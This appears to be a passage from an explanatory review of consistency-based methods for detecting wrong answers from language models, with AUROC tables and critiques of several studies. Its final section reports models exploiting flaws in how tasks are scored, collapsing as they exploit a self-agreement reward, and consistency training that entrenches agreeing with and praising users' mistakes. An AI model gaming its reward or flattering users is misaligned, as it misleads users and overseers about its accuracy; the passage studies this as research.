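Here $A$ is the agreement among answers to the original question, $B$ is the agreement among answers with an added sentence, and $C$ is the agreement between the two groups. Like the earlier control for run-to-run variation, the formula compares agreement within and across conditions. These are the scores of four imaginary models:

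| Model | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always guesses among four options | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Gives one answer without the sentence and another with it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first three models get the same score, so a high score can mean knowledge, a fixed mistake or steady guessing.

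The researchers measured how well the score separated right from wrong answers with a statistic called AUROC. This is the chance that a question the model usually gets right has a higher score than one it usually gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. They compared their method with the agreement among answers to a repeated question and to a reworded one:

| Benchmark | Added sentence | Repeated question | Reworded question |
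|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| FActScore (short biographies) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| MMLU High School Statistics (multiple choice) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 |

Consistency was far more informative than asking the models how confident they were, which gave AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.54.

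The figures for reworded questions need an explanation before anyone relies on them. On SVAMP, the AUROC for rewording is exactly 0.020 lower than the AUROC for repetition for all 16 models. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to differ by the same amount each time. Changes in meaning, which Wu, Jiang and Aragam give as the reason for the weaker results with rewording, would not affect every model equally.

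The researchers also may not have used exactly the formula they printed. A simpler version that uses only $C$ did about as well on SimpleQA, with an AUROC of 0.813. This is surprising because a model that gives a different wrong answer every time would score about 1 with the full formula and about 0 with the simpler one.

Most high-scoring answers can be wrong even when the AUROC is good. Suppose a model answers 15% of questions correctly, and 75% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones score above a cutoff. Only about 35% of the answers above the cutoff are right, because the model gives far more wrong answers than right ones. SimpleQA is hard enough that most of the tested models have this problem.

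### Why the statistics questions were harder

The score was much less informative for statistics questions than for arithmetic problems. One likely reason is that multiple-choice answers, as in the study by Lunardi's team, can vary less. One of the three wrong options may also be especially tempting.

The statistics benchmark also contained a cluster of questions that models got wrong in the same way with or without an added sentence. The researchers suggest that certain statistical concepts trigger shared misconceptions. For example, one question asks what happens to the standard deviation of house values if every value rises by $5,000. The standard deviation stays the same, but a model could consistently answer that it rises.

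The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for a single letter, and Shimgekar and colleagues found that small changes matter more when models give one-token answers.

The AUROC also varied widely between models around the average of 0.597. It was 0.793 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.753 for GPT-4.1, but 0.493 for GPT-4.1 nano. On other benchmarks too, the score was generally more informative for larger Llama and Mistral models than for smaller ones.

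The researchers later added ten newer models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5, and tested them only on the statistics questions. Models released later tended to be more consistent, and the researchers concluded that newer models were becoming "progressively more credible". The evidence for this is weak, because the statistics questions were the benchmark on which their consistency score was worst at separating right from wrong answers. Newer models may well know more statistics, but they could also score higher by repeating the same mistakes more reliably, and accuracy figures would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

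### The consistency hypothesis

Many methods for detecting wrong answers assume that right answers resemble one another more than wrong ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested three versions of this assumption:

1. A right answer is more similar to the other right answers than a wrong answer is.
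2. Right answers are more similar to one another than wrong answers are to one another.
3. A right answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than a wrong answer is.

Only the third is useful without an answer key. It can fail when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is "1932", but a model answers "1923" seven times and "1932" three times. Each wrong answer then matches six of the other nine, while each right one matches only two.

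The researchers generated 30 answers to each question in eight sets, using the same wording each time. The sets covered question answering, summarizing, and translating requests into SQL, a language for searching databases. All three versions held on average across the eight sets. The researchers also used an answer's average similarity to the others to predict whether it was right. The best AUROCs were 0.85 on CoQA, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.76 on the SQL set Spider.

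For questions and summaries, this result follows partly from how a right answer was defined. An answer counted as right if it shared enough words with the official one, and two answers that share many words with the same text will often share words with each other. The SQL results avoid this problem because an answer there counted as right if it returned the right data.

The hypothesis is also more reliable for groups of questions than for single ones. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the researchers had to pool the answers to five or six questions before the third version reached statistical significance in 60% of groups. So it is risky to trust a single answer just because it resembles the others.

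Consistency can still help decide when to withhold an answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models as agents. For three of them, answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points, but it left 38–46% of questions unanswered. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy by at most 2 points.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that contradict the hypothesis. They called an error self-consistent if a model's usual answer was wrong and 15 further answers, generated with some randomness in word choice, all meant the same thing. They counted these errors in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but at least as many self-consistent ones.

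As models improve, a consistency check may catch a smaller share of their errors. Suppose that per 100 questions, a small model makes 30 errors that vary across repeated answers and 10 that stay the same, while a large model makes 10 of each. A check that catches every varying error would catch 75% of the small model's errors but only 50% of the large model's.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for varying errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. This follows almost directly from the definition, since semantic entropy measures variation and so cannot detect errors that do not vary. Results below 0.5 are possible because correct answers sometimes vary, which gives them higher entropy than these errors.

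Comparing different models can help detect errors that one model makes consistently. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

### Should wrong answers be inconsistent?

Zheng and colleagues proposed that a good model should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong, so they scored consistency separately for right and wrong answers. After a model answered a question, they put its answer in 20 multiple-choice questions, each with three false alternatives and an "unsure" option. The answer's consistency was the share of those 20 questions in which the model chose it again.

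None of the 26 models scored best on both measures. Models that were more consistent when right also tended to be more consistent when wrong, with a correlation of 0.81 when the prompt contained no examples. Larger models were more consistent in both cases.

The argument for the proposal is that an error is easier to notice when it varies. Someone who asks twice and gets two different dates knows that something is wrong, but may trust a wrong date more if it comes back both times. Most people ask only once, though, and a wrong answer does them just as much harm even if the model would have given a different one the next time.

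To meet the proposed goal of varying only its wrong answers, a model would have to identify which ones are wrong, and in those cases it should say "I don't know" instead. If it can only estimate how likely each answer is to be right, varying its answers lowers its accuracy. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 60% chance that a bridge opened in 1932 and a 40% chance that it opened in 1923. It will be right on 60% of such questions if it always gives the more likely year, but on only 52% ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$) if it gives each year in proportion to its chance.

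The score for wrong answers can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model makes 40 errors per 100 questions, of which 10 have a consistency of 1 and 30 have a consistency of 0.2. The average is 0.4. If its developers fix the 30 varying errors, the average rises to 1, although the model has made no new mistakes. Zheng and colleagues also report a combined score that avoids this problem by multiplying each kind of consistency by how often it occurs:

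$$\text{combined} = r\,C_r - w\,C_w$$

Here $r$ and $w$ are the shares of right and wrong answers, and $C_r$ and $C_w$ are their consistency scores. In the example, the penalty for wrong answers falls from 0.16 to 0.10 when the developers fix the errors. Separate scores are therefore useful for describing a model's errors, as long as the tester also reports the number of errors.

### Questions about beliefs

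For a question about opinions, there is no right answer for a score to be evidence about. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared three sets of objective multiple-choice questions with three sets of statements about politics, values and beliefs. They tested Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with seven kinds of changes to the prompt and measured the share of the most common answer:

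| Change | Objective questions | Belief-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Rewording | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| New labels for the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| New layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| New order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

The first average means that accuracy across the objective prompts was at most about 85%, because a model can't be right more often than it gives its most common answer. The second average doesn't limit accuracy, because neither agreeing nor disagreeing with a political statement is an error. If a model agrees with a statement under one layout and disagrees under another, a researcher should not report either answer as the model's view. If it always agrees, the view may be stable, or the model may tend to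 choose "agree" whatever the statement.

The results for the order of options are hard to interpret. The researchers converted new labels back to the original options before comparing answers, but they do not describe doing the same for reordered options. If they compared only letters, a model that chose the same correct answer after it moved from A to C would look inconsistent. Without the option-order results, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86, so belief-style answers are still less stable, but by a smaller margin.

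### When the score becomes a training target

Some developers train models to give consistent answers because this requires no answer key. In one common method, the model answers a question several times and gets a reward for each answer that matches the most frequent one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the model towards the answer it already gives most often, whether or not that answer is right.

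Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, one wrong answer 45% of the time, and another 15% of the time. Training that rewards agreement can raise its agreement on this question from 0.385 to 1 while lowering its accuracy from 40% to 0. If the right answer had been the one given 45% of the time, accuracy would have risen to 100%. The overall effect depends on how often the model's most common answer is right, so this training can help at first. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes models that improved and then collapsed as they learned to exploit the reward.

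A model's agreement with itself can rise without a matching rise in accuracy. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's agreement rose much faster when it trained on its own majority answers to competition math problems than when it trained on the true answers, but its accuracy did not keep up. A model's answer can even stop depending on the question, as in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), where a small model mostly settled on the same letter for 64 multiple-choice questions.

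A model's earlier training also affects the outcome. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested rewards based on a model's own outputs. Qwen models with extensive earlier training in math and science applied what they learned to new problems, while Llama3.2-3B did so only after extra training on written-out reasoning.

Training for consistency can affect behavior as well as accuracy. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave models one of four faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training, in 602 runs. Two of the methods, BCT and ACT, train a model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue. BCT works on the model's answers and ACT on its internal states.

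| Fault | Runs that reduced it, across methods | Average change with BCT (points) | Average change with ACT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad harmful behavior learned from narrow bad examples | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on irrelevant patterns | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Agreeing with a user's mistakes | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

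Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behavior that varies and reinforces behavior that is already stable. Models exploited scoring flaws in many different ways, but when they agreed with users, they validated and praised them in much the same way each time.

Other results complicate this explanation. Training models on single answers they had generated, without selecting for agreement, also reduced the first two faults, and it did not make models agree with users' mistakes more often. Self-training may therefore account for much of the improvement, while selecting answers may cause the increase in agreement with users' mistakes. But selecting answers with a separate reward model that scores their quality produced the same pattern of benefits and harm, so the harm is not specific to selecting for consistency.

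An earlier study by Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT made models less likely to agree with users' mistakes. Africa and Mani explain that those models usually responded well when the prompt had no misleading cue, so training spread that good behavior, whereas their own models already had the fault and training spread it further. In their experiments, consistency training made the base version of Llama 3.1 agree with users' mistakes 19.8 points more often, but the rate fell by 0.2 points for the version already trained to follow instructions.
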